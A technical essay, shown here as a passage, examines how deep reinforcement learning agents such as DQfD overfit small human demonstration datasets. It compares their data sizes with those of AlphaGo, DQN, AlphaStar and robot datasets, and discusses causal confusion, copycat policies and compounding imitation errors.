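# Overfitting in deep reinforcement learning from small demonstration datasets

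## Demonstrations, representations and overfitting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. An agent that starts from nothing may need millions of steps before it does anything sensible, which is acceptable in a video game but often not on a real robot. Researchers therefore often start with demonstrations, recordings of an expert (usually a person) doing the task. The network learns first from these recordings and then from its own experience.

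Demonstrations take human time to record, so there are often few of them. A large network can overfit a small set of recordings, meaning that it fits them very closely but learns little that helps in other situations. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained agents on 42 Atari games, using a handful of human-played episodes for each game. They remarked that such a small dataset makes it harder to learn "a good representation without over-fitting". This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Testing it requires defining a representation and deciding what counts as overfitting in an agent that first copies an expert and then learns by itself.

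### An agent playing Pong

In Pong, a table-tennis game, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A miss gives the opponent a point, and the first to 21 wins. In the set-up that Hester and colleagues used, the state, s, consists of four recent screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The agent needs more than one image because a single image would not show which way the ball is going. The agent chooses one of 18 joystick actions, a, and repeats it for four video frames, so it decides about fifteen times a second. The reward, r, is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 at every other step. A transition is one step, with its state, action, reward and next state. An episode is a whole game.

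A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on the state. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.99, so a point won 100 decisions from now (about seven seconds of play) is worth 0.99^100, or roughly 0.37, of a point won immediately.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Suppose the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner and the paddle sits just above its path. Moving down has a high Q-value, because it leads to a return and perhaps a point, while moving up has a low one. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could play perfectly by always taking the action with the largest value. Those Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

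Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is an average over any randomness in the game. DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, uses this equation as its training signal. The network estimates both sides, and training reduces the squared difference between them, which is the temporal-difference (TD) loss. The agent keeps its past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. Training never gives the network the correct Q-value, because part of the target is the network's own estimate for the next state.

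### Copying the expert

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, without using rewards. For Atari, the network outputs a probability for each of the 18 actions, and training raises the probability of the action the expert took.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines behavioral cloning for the simplest case, a table with one row per state. If the recordings contain N(s) visits to state s, and the expert took action a in N(s, a) of them, the cloned policy takes a with probability N(s, a) / N(s). In states missing from the recordings, it picks an action at random. Such a table would be nearly useless in Pong, since most screens an agent meets differ from every recorded one by at least one pixel. A network is useful here because it can generalize from a recorded screen to a similar one, if it has learned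 which screens should count as similar.

Behavioral cloning has the expert's action as a label for every state it trains on, but it trains only on states the expert visited and cannot discover better actions. Reinforcement learning has to try actions and wait for rewards, sometimes for a long time, but it trains on the states its own policy reaches, including those its mistakes lead to, and it can outperform the expert.

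In Pong, Hester and colleagues report that their human player scored between −12 and 0 over three games. A network trained only to imitate that player averaged −20.4, losing almost every point. DQfD, their method for combining imitation with reinforcement learning, reached 10.7. An agent trained without demonstrations reached 16.7, so given enough practice, the demonstrations did not raise the final score on this game.

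### What a representation is

A representation is a function φ that turns a state into a list of d numbers, the features φ(s). Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a value network as a "two-part approximation": an adjustable φ, which can be as complicated as one likes, and a linear layer on top. For Q-values the linear layer computes

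Q(s, a) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a

with one list of weights w_a and one constant b_a for each action. A cloning network has the same form, except that its outputs are action scores, which a further step turns into probabilities. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likewise places the representation at the last layer before the output, for the practical reason that everything after it is then linear and easier to analyse.

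Two states with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same Q-values. If φ maps two Pong screens that differ only in the score display to almost the same point, what the network learns about one also applies to the other. This transfer doesn't happen when φ mainly encodes which recorded screen the agent is looking at.

DQN's network makes this concrete. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as a few lines of code, from which one can count the parameters for a game with 18 actions:

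| Layer | Size of output | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input: four grey images | 84 × 84 × 4 | 0 |
| Convolution: 32 filters, 8 × 8, step 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution: 64 filters, 4 × 4, step 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution: 64 filters, 3 × 3, step 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected hidden layer | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Linear output | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | 1,693,362 |

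A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so it needs few parameters. The fully connected layer has a separate weight from each of the 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 convolutional outputs to each of its 512 units, and it holds about 95% of the network's 1.7 million parameters. The layer's 512 outputs make up φ(s).

Because its weights differ from position to position, this layer does not automatically apply what it learns about a ball in one corner to a ball in another. It is a natural place to look for memorisation, though a parameter count alone cannot show that memorisation happens there. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the connection into it the bottleneck. Using a different convolutional network on Atari games, they found that enlarging this connection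 alone hurt performance about as much as enlarging the whole network to the same parameter count. Their agents learned from their own play with no demonstrations, so the result concerns where large networks go wrong, and small datasets only by analogy. (They also use "representation" for the convolutional output. From here on the word means the last hidden layer.)

DQfD's network was bigger than DQN's. Hester and colleagues used the design from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which keeps DQN's three convolutional layers and then splits into two streams of 512 units each. One stream estimates how good the state is, and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the average action. The network combines the two linearly into Q-values, so the definition above still holds, with 1,024 features in place of 512. The network has about 3.3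 million parameters by the same count. The Pong recordings contained 17,719 transitions, or one for every 186 parameters.

It is harder to say what makes a representation good, but Bellemare and colleagues give an example of a bad one. The representation φ(s) is a single number, the expected future reward of one policy from state s. With a weight of 1 on φ(s), the network predicts that policy's value with zero error. But in Pong, very different positions of the ball and paddle can have the same expected reward, and φ(s) is then the same for all of them, so it would be of little use for learning to play differently. Bellemare and colleagues therefore grade a representation by its worst error over the value functions of all policies. Few people would compute that grade for a real game, but the example also applies to demonstrations, because features that suffice to predict one expert's actions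 in the recorded states need not contain any other information.

### Three meanings of overfitting

In ordinary supervised learning, overfitting means low error on the training data and higher error on new data of the same kind. For an agent that starts with demonstrations, the word can refer to three different problems.

**Higher error on unseen demonstrations** is the textbook case of overfitting. Cowling (2026) explains in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* that a cloned policy is trained to predict which action the demonstrator chose, given the camera images and joint readings. A large network can do this accurately on its training recordings by memorising them, so the researcher keeps some demonstrations out of training and measures the policy's error on those. This error is called the held-out loss, or the action error when it compares the policy's final output actions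 with the expert's. In Cowling's experiments with a small robot arm, policies trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted those 12 almost perfectly and succeeded least often at the task.

A user would notice **failure when the agent acts**. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what it sees next, and small errors can carry it into states that no demonstration covers. Testing on held-out demonstrations misses some of these failures. In Cowling's trials, the most common failure was an arm that never left its resting position, which ended 96% of the trials for one type of policy. No held-out set could have revealed this failure, because the demonstrator moved in every demonstration.

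Held-out loss can get worse while the success rate improves. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a chess king from one named square to another. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates and had more than doubled by the end. The success rate was zero at the lowest loss and 10% at the end, so stopping when the loss was lowest would have kept the worse policy. Each model was tested in 1,000 trials, so the rise in success is not measurement noise, although there was only one training run per setting.

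**Features that later reinforcement learning cannot use** are the most serious possibility for an agent like DQfD, because the damage would outlast the demonstrations. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced an extreme case. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. In a second experiment, they gave a freshly initialised agent the replay buffer of one that was failing because it trained too often on its early data. The new agent learned quickly, so the problem was the failing agent's network, not the data.

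The early data in those experiments came from the agent's own unskilled play rather than an expert's, so they are indirect evidence about demonstrations. Overfitting may also be the wrong explanation. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer work has moved away from early overfitting and towards explanations based on measurable properties of the network: units that have stopped responding, weights that have grown too large, and features that have collapsed onto a few dimensions.

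Fitting a few demonstrations very closely does not by itself ruin a network's features. de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2017), in *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN's layers to predict the actions of a non-expert human, using about 11,000 frames per game. They continued until the training loss was close to zero, by which time the network had trained on each frame more than 400 times on average. In all three games tested, DQN agents that started from these layers learned faster than agents that started from random weights, and the gain in average reward was statistically significant in Pong and Freeway.

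Even when its features are good, a cloned policy can hamper later learning through the probabilities it gives to actions. Suppose an expert takes a certain action on 5% of visits to a state, and the demonstrations include ten visits. There is a 60% chance that none of them shows the action, in which case the table described earlier gives it probability zero. An agent that gathers experience by running the cloned policy will then never try it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks such missing actions prevent later reinforcement learning from ever matching the demonstrator.

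Hester and colleagues seem to have had features in mind when they wrote "a good representation", but they report no held-out loss and no measurement of the features. The network that only cloned the human scored below that player's best game in all 42 games. Overfitting is one possible cause, but in most games the network could not reproduce all of the player's actions even on the recordings it had trained on, which is evidence against memorisation. They suggest that people may act on information missing from the agent's four images. They call their dataset "smaller" in comparison with AlphaGo's 30 million expert moves and the more than 200 million frames that DQN generated by playing.

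## How much data AlphaGo, DQN and imitation-based agents learned from

AlphaGo's human data is reported in board positions, DQN's data in video frames, and the DQfD demonstrations of Hester and colleagues in transitions of four frames each. When all three are measured in transitions, AlphaGo had about 1,350 times as much human data as DQfD had for an average Atari title, and DQN generated about 2,300 times as much data as DQfD had. AlphaGo's data also included about 31,000 times as many separate games played as DQfD's demonstrations for an average title.

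### Frames, decisions and positions

DQN trained on about 200 million Atari frames per game, equivalent to about 38 days of play. DeepMind's 2015 paper gives the total as 50 million frames, but this must be the number of decisions, each of which the agent repeats for four frames. The paper equates its 50 million frames with about 38 days of play, and an Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so 50 million frames would last only 9.6 days, while 200 million would last 38.6. Hester and colleagues give the total as more than 200 million frames.

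In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) reran DQN on 60 games for 200 million frames each. The agent made one decision every four frames, so they stored 50 million transitions per game. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) likewise converts 50,000 frames a second into 12,500 transitions. DQfD's demonstrations should therefore be compared with 50 million transitions. Hester and colleagues say that reinforcement learning gave their agents "three orders of magnitude" more data than the demonstrations did. This also fits 50 million better, since that is 2,300 times the average demonstration set, whereas 200 million would be 9,200 times.

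The demonstrations are short. At fifteen transitions a second, the 5,574 transitions in the smallest set, for Road Runner, amount to just over six minutes of play. The largest set, for Q-Bert, has 75,472 transitions, or 84 minutes. Pong is near the middle of the range, with 20 minutes. The player recorded between three and twelve episodes of each game, most often five. The 42 games total 911,615 transitions and 218 episodes, a little under 17 hours. Only the smallest sets fit Hester and colleagues' description of data that a person can produce "in just a few minutes of gameplay".

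AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. It searches possible continuations using two neural networks: a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates who will win. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a policy network by behaviour cloning. Their data came from KGS, an online Go server, and contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, each position paired with the move the human chose. They set aside a million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million.

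| Agent | Who played | Transitions | Episodes | Playing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQfD, smallest set (Road Runner) | One human | 5,574 | 5 | 6 minutes |
| DQfD, average of 42 games | One human | 21,705 | 5.2 | 24 minutes |
| DQfD, largest set (Q-Bert) | One human | 75,472 | 5 | 84 minutes |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Many strong humans | 29.4 million | 160,000 | No fixed pace |
| DQN, each game | The agent | 50 million | At least 1,852 | 38.6 days |

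The minimum number of episodes for DQN comes from a later set-up in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also runs for 50 million decisions and stops any episode that reaches 108,000 frames, or half an hour. Many Atari games end much sooner. If DQN's episodes had been as long as the human player's, about 4,200 transitions each, DQN would have played about 12,000 episodes.

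The size of DQfD's dataset varied by Atari game. AlphaGo's dataset had 390 to 5,300 times as many transitions, and DQN's had 660 to 9,000 times as many.

The number of separate episodes matters because neighbouring transitions are very similar. Two successive Pong states share three of their four images, and the recorded action is often the same too, because a person rarely moves the joystick fifteen times a second. An average Atari episode supplied 4,182 transitions, compared with 184 positions from an average Go game. DQfD had fewer examples than AlphaGo, and they came from far fewer independent attempts. Even 160,000 games can be too few for some purposes. When AlphaGo's value network was trained on the KGS games, it memorised their outcomes.

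Counting episodes also distorts the comparison, because Go openings recur from game to game and a 17-minute episode of Q-Bert includes many different screens. The difference in useful variety probably lies between the 1,350 and the 31,000.

### What a transition is worth

A demonstrated transition gives more direct instruction than one from the agent's own play. The three recorded games of Pong give the network 17,719 examples of what a person did but at most 123 non-zero rewards, because a game to 21 has at most 41 points. In this respect, the ratio of 2,300 overstates DQN's advantage, although DQN's data also cover the states that its own mistakes lead to.

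DQN also keeps replacing its data. Its replay buffer holds the latest million transitions, and for every four new ones the agent trains on a random batch of 32 (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015, *Prioritized Experience Replay*). Each transition is therefore used eight times on average before it drops out. A full buffer holds 18.5 hours of play, about 46 times as much data as DQfD's average demonstration set, and all of it comes from fairly recent versions of the agent's own policy.

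Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this renewal matters. They trained new agents on the complete record of DQN's training, 50 million transitions per game, without letting them play. With the same algorithm and the same number of updates, the new agents did worse than the original in all but a few games. Even with five times as many updates, the new agents beat the original in only 17 of 60 games. So a fixed dataset can be a handicap even when it is thousands of times larger than DQfD's. But when they switched to Adam, a different rule for adjusting the weights, the agents trained on the fixed record beat the original in 41 games. They credit the record's size and its variety, from DQN's first random moves to its best play, both of which a few episodes by one person lack.

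DQfD is limited to a fixed dataset only during pre-training. It then plays for itself, and Hester and colleagues report its scores over 200 million "steps". These are probably frames, since *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* lists 200 million frames for the agent that DQfD extends. If so, DQfD gets 50 million transitions, the same as DQN, and the human recordings are about 0.04% of everything it sees on an average game. DQN's total is therefore a poor basis for judging the size of DQfD's demonstration set.

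AlphaGo's human games are a much fairer comparison, because both networks learned from a fixed set of recorded human actions. AlphaGo also trained by playing itself. Silver and colleagues improved a copy of the policy network over 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, eight times the number in the human dataset. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Yet the complete program played better when the original proposed the moves, which Silver and colleagues suggest is because people consider a more varied range of good moves. The network that guided AlphaGo's search had thus learned only from the 28.4 million human positions, and self-play did not make up for anything it had failed to learn from them. DQfD can correct a poor start by playing, unless pre-training has damaged its features.

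The amount of demonstration data also poorly predicts how well imitation works across Atari games. The network trained only to imitate the human reached 44% of the player's best score on Road Runner, the game with the fewest transitions, but only 5% on Q-Bert, which has the most, and 0.2% on Seaquest, which has the second most. This is probably because a skilled player survives longer, so the games this person played best tend to have both long recordings and scores that are hard to match. Measuring the value of extra demonstrations requires varying their number within a single game, and Hester and colleagues report no such experiment.

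### StarCraft and robot datasets

Some later agents had far more human data than AlphaGo. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its developers then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. For one of the game's three races, this raised its win rate against the built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. Reinforcement learning then took the agent from the top 16% of human players to the top 0.15%.

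Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, assembled a larger dataset from the same public archive. It contains 1.4 million games, each seen from both sides, for a total of 2.8 million episodes. The games add up to more than 30 years of play. The dataset records the game only when the player acted, which gives 3.5 billion observations, or about one every half second. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports training on 309,571 games, all between players of one race, and then further training on 1,500 games with at least one very strong player.

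Robot demonstrations usually come from people who steer the arms by remote control, so every hour of data takes an hour of someone's work. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they describe as the largest open dataset of this kind. It holds 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours of a two-armed robot doing 195 household, packing and assembly tasks. At 30 steps a second, that is about 384 million steps. By their count, the earlier AgiBot-World dataset has about 3,000 hours, MolmoAct2's has 720 and DROID has 350. Their own unreleased collection has 7,000 hours.

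| Dataset | Steps | Episodes | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar | About 2.4 billion (estimate) | 971,000 games, two sides each | About 20 years (estimate) |
| AlphaStar Unplugged | 3.5 billion | 2.8 million | Over 30 years |
| ABC-130K, all tasks | 384 million | 134,806 | 148 days |
| ABC-130K, average task | 2 million | 691 | 18 hours |
| One robot task, usual range | 140,000 to 570,000 (estimate) | 50 to 200 | 1.3 to 5.3 hours (estimate) |

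The AlphaStar estimates assume games as long as those in AlphaStar Unplugged. The estimates in the last row assume that each demonstration lasts 95 seconds, the average in ABC-130K, though many robot tasks are shorter.

The last row, with 50 to 200 demonstrations, is the nearest modern equivalent of DQfD's data. Kripner and Straka's 100 demonstrations of moving a chess king fall within that range, and Cowling's smallest set, with 12, falls well below it. The range is ten to forty times as many episodes as DQfD had for a typical game. A robot developer may still be worse off, because a robot can't easily make up the shortage with 50 million transitions of its own.

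Whether a dataset is large also depends on how many actions the task allows. An Atari agent has 18 actions and a Go player about 250 legal moves. Mathieu and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft II player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, so even billions of observations leave nearly all of them untried. Agarwal and colleagues learned good Q-values from 50 million recorded transitions per Atari game. Mathieu and colleagues had 70 times as many observations, but all the agents they trained with Q-values did worse than plain behaviour cloning, probably because StarCraft II has so many more possible actions. Overfitting was also still a problem with this much data. Mathieu and colleagues normally show the network the player's previous action, but they left out the action's target location on the map because including it caused too much overfitting.

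AlphaStar and TStarBot-X learned from hundreds of thousands of games before their developers trained them on a small, select set. Allshire and colleagues did much the same for folding a cardboard box, a task at which their general robot policy never succeeded. They recorded ten more hours of demonstrations under stricter instructions and continued training on those. DQfD's network, by contrast, starts from random weights, so before it begins to play, it can learn about the screen only from a few minutes or an hour of recordings.

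### Passes over the data

A network can train on a small dataset many times, and it can memorise more of the examples with each pass. The average number of passes is the number of updates times the batch size, divided by the number of distinct examples.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network for 340 million updates on batches of 16, or 5.44 billion examples. They included every rotation and reflection of each position, which turned 28.4 million training positions into 227 million. The network therefore trained on each version about 24 times, or on each original position about 192 times, counting all eight versions together.

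DQfD makes 750,000 updates before it starts to play. If it uses the batch size of 32 that Schaul and colleagues give for DQN, it processes 24 million examples, or about 318 passes over the Q-Bert demonstrations and 4,306 over those for Road Runner. A batch size of 64 would double the number of passes. The counts differ because Hester and colleagues used the same number of updates for every game, regardless of how much data it had. On Q-Bert, DQfD repeated its data less than twice as often as AlphaGo repeated each original position, but on Road Runner it repeated its data 22 times as often.

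These figures are averages, since DQfD samples transitions with a large TD error more often. This bias is mild during pre-training. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to (|δ| + 1)^0.4, where δ is its latest TD error, so a transition with an error of 3 is drawn only about 1.7 times as often as one with no error. The totals are also minimums, because DQfD keeps sampling the demonstrations after it starts to play.

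| Training run | Examples drawn | Distinct examples | Average passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQfD pre-training, Road Runner | 24 million | 5,574 | 4,306 |
| DQfD pre-training, Q-Bert | 24 million | 75,472 | 318 |
| AlphaGo, original positions | 5.44 billion | 28.4 million | 192 |
| AlphaGo, with rotations and reflections | 5.44 billion | 227 million | 24 |
| DQN | 400 million | 50 million | 8 |
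| AlphaStar Unplugged | About 10 billion | 3.5 billion | 2.9 |
| ABC-130K, all tasks | 0.92 or 1.84 billion | 384 million | 2.4 or 4.8 |
| Box folding, added demonstrations | 54 million | 1.08 million | 50 |

ABC-130K has two values in the table because Allshire and colleagues give the batch size as 4,608 in their main text and 9,216 in an appendix. Their policies predict the next 30 actions at every step, so each recorded action is a training target about 30 times as often as the table indicates.

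A high number of passes does not prove that a network has overfitted. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor pre-trained networks on each frame more than 400 times, and these networks still gave DQN a better start than random weights did. But DQfD made several thousand passes over six minutes of Road Runner play, far more than the other agents here, so if repetition harms DQfD, one would expect to see it on that game. DQfD scored 50,200 on Road Runner, well above the human's best of 20,200 and close to the 51,688 of the agent without demonstrations. It was also ahead of that agent for the first 36 million steps. The repeated passes may have affected the network, but they did not stop it from learning the game.

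## How a network overfits to a few demonstrations

A network that trains on the same six minutes of play thousands of times can memorise them, but how much this harms it depends on the recordings. Neighbouring steps are so alike that they provide few independent examples, and one memorised action can fit a long run of them. Some things on the screen predict the expert's action without being the reason for it. Experts also rarely make beginners' mistakes, so their recordings seldom show how to recover from them. More demonstrations fix the shortage of independent examples but only partly fix the other problems.

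### Many positions, one label

AlphaGo's value network memorised game outcomes when Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games. They then made a new dataset by having the policy network play itself and keeping only one position from each game.

| Training data | Positions | Games | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human games | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
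| Self-play games | 30 million | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The errors are mean squared differences between the predicted and the actual result. The two datasets contain about the same number of positions, but the self-play positions come from almost 190 times as many games. Training on them reduced the gap between training and test error from 0.18 to 0.008. The training error rose, as expected if memorising had kept it low. Self-play games may also be easier to predict than human ones, which could explain some of the drop in test error but hardly why the gap almost disappeared.

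Successive positions in a game differ by one stone, yet all 184 positions of an average game are labeled with the same winner. Suppose Black builds an unusual shape in a corner on move 20 and goes on to win. The shape stays on the board, so a network that learns "this shape means Black wins" gets more than 160 training examples right, even though the rule is useless in any other game. Learning to judge positions properly would also lower the error on those examples, but it is much harder, and it never brings the error to zero because players sometimes lose from good positions.

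A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much data is left after allowing for this:

effective examples = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of positions and m is the number per game. The correlation ρ measures how much two positions from the same game share the unpredictable part of their labels, such as the effect of a late blunder that changes the winner. If they share it completely (ρ = 1), the 29.4 million human positions are equivalent to 160,000 independent examples, one per game. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 318,000.

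AlphaGo's policy network learned from the same human games but did much better on new ones. It predicted 57.0% of the human moves in held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. Its inputs were just as repetitive, but each position had its own label. The network may have done some memorising too, but it could not have predicted moves in new positions this well by memorising alone.

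Kripner and Straka trained a value function to grade each moment of their chess-playing robot arm's own attempts by predicting how the attempt would turn out. One version was built on the same 3-billion-parameter network as the policy and trained for two passes over the data. It memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. They replaced it with a 500-million-parameter network trained for a single pass. Four seconds into unseen attempts, before the gripper had grasped the king, the smaller network ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. They changed the network size and the number of passes together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

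Even the smaller network had an average error of 205 control steps (about 14 seconds) on unseen episodes, compared with 135 (9 seconds) on the training episodes. It could overfit this much in one pass over the frames because every frame of an episode leads to the same outcome, so it had probably trained on each outcome hundreds of times.

In DQfD's Atari recordings, neighbouring transitions share labels to a lesser degree. If the player typically held the joystick in one direction for half a second, or seven to eight transitions, the 17,719 Pong transitions would contain about 2,400 separate decisions. The targets for Q-values are similar too: at a step without reward, the target is 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state, so neighbouring targets usually differ by about 1%. (For actions that the player never took, the recordings provide no target at all, a separate problem for which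 DQfD has its own loss.)

### Cues that predict the action without causing it

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings whose images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on. This works almost perfectly on the recordings, because braking lasts for many frames and the light is on in nearly all of them. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. If the images left out the dashboard, the network would have to rely on seeing pedestrians instead.

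Causal confusion occurs when a network bases its action on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. For example, a driving network can learn to brake when the brake light is on, even though the light is on because the expert braked. Held-out demonstrations do not expose the mistake, because the light and the expert's braking occur together there too. It shows only when the network is driving, because the light then no longer matches when the expert would brake.

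To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks, including the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, one network in each pair saw the ordinary screen, and the other saw the same screen with a small digit showing the expert's previous action. The networks with ordinary inputs earned rewards closer to the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the digit had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward.

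Such a cue is hard to detect from the recordings alone. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the expert's action depends on two state variables. De Haan and colleagues calculated that these variables carry 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action. The expert's previous action carries 0.654 bits, more than the first variable does, even though it doesn't cause the expert's next action.

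To find the true causes, they therefore trained a single network to play with any subset of its inputs switched off, tried different subsets in the game, and favoured those that earned more reward. For Pong they had compressed the screen to 30 features, which gives over a billion subsets, so they fitted a simple linear model to the results instead of trying them all. The subset they selected this way kept the ball and paddles and dropped the digit. With that subset, the network played as well as one trained on the same kind of compressed screen without the digit. This is good evidence that the digit had caused the poor play.

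The ordinary Pong screen already has cues like the digit the researchers planted. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) cloned an expert from normal Pong images, and the cloned policies did badly when the score was hidden. Policies trained with the score hidden played better, and they also worked when the score was visible again.

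The score has no bearing on where the paddle should go, but a network can easily use it to recognise part of a recording. A particular score, such as 3–7, occurs at most once in a game and lasts for one rally. In DQfD's three recorded games of Pong, it can therefore occur in at most three rallies, so the digits are almost enough to identify which part of which recording a frame comes from. With thousands of games, the same score would appear in thousands of different rallies and be much less useful for memorising, so the shortcut is partly a result of the small dataset.

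Park, Seo and colleagues also trained policies on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. In Pong, plain behaviour cloning scored 3.2, and a version that hid random objects from the network during training scored 14.2. Across the 27 games, the mean score rose from 73% to 106% of a human reference score, though the median rose only from 44% to 51%. These gains only imperfectly measure the damage from shortcuts, because hiding objects may help in other ways and lowered the score in a few games, such as Asterix and Breakout. In a test on eight of the games, the gain persisted across datasets of 5 to 50 demonstrations.

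### Copying the previous action

A network is especially likely to rely on the expert's last action, because people usually keep doing what they are doing. If a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and pulling away when it turns green, a network that always repeats the previous action is right at every step but one. If that network controls the car, it waits at the light forever. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that such copying occurs when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can work out the previous action from its input.

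DQfD's Atari set-up meets both conditions. The four images that show the ball's direction also show which way the paddle just moved. If the player changes direction every half second, a network that copied the last action would match the player's choice in about 13 of every 15 decisions without using any information about the ball. No one has tested whether DQfD's cloned networks copy the last action.

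Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They gave the networks only the robot's joint positions, so a network needed two successive observations to estimate speed. After training, they measured how well a separate small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The table gives the results for five of the tasks.

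| Task | Expert's prediction error, as a multiple of the clone's | Reward, one observation | Reward, two observations | Expert's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Humanoid | 39 | 587 | 565 | 4,963 |

Adding a second observation raised the reward in every task except Humanoid, so in these experiments copying reduced the benefit of the observation history but rarely eliminated it. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move, and a Walker2d clone fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it.

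A further experiment, in Hopper, connects the low rewards more directly to copying. Wen and colleagues penalised the network for keeping information about the previous action beyond what it needed to predict the next one. The original network had achieved its low error by copying, and the penalty raised the mean squared error on held-out demonstrations more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. However, the reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683.

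Cowling sees the same pattern in his robot arms that never left their resting position. Human operators often pause before they begin, so the recordings open with the arm still, and the correct action at that point is to keep it still. When he cut these pauses from the training data of one type of policy, without adding any demonstrations, successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70.

Copying can even be the best possible solution to the training problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot set-up in which one of the network's inputs also forms part of its target. It points out that the network can reproduce this part exactly by copying it, and that no amount of data removes the shortcut. Some researchers prefer to call all such failures covariate shift, meaning that the network receives different inputs when it acts than it did in training.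 That description is compatible with blaming a misleading cue, because the cue causes errors only once the inputs change.

### When small errors add up

A network can fail even without misleading cues, because small errors can lead it to states absent from the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make further errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

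The argument is short. Take an episode of T decisions in which each step is worth at most one unit of reward, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone would choose a different action in the state where the expert is at step t, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert would have reached. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. In the worst case, it earns nothing from then on and loses T − t + 1 units, which is never more than T. Adding this up over all steps gives

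expected loss ≤ Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = εT²

If the clone's mistakes didn't affect its later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be only εT. The extra factor of T comes from the further mistakes that can follow the first one.

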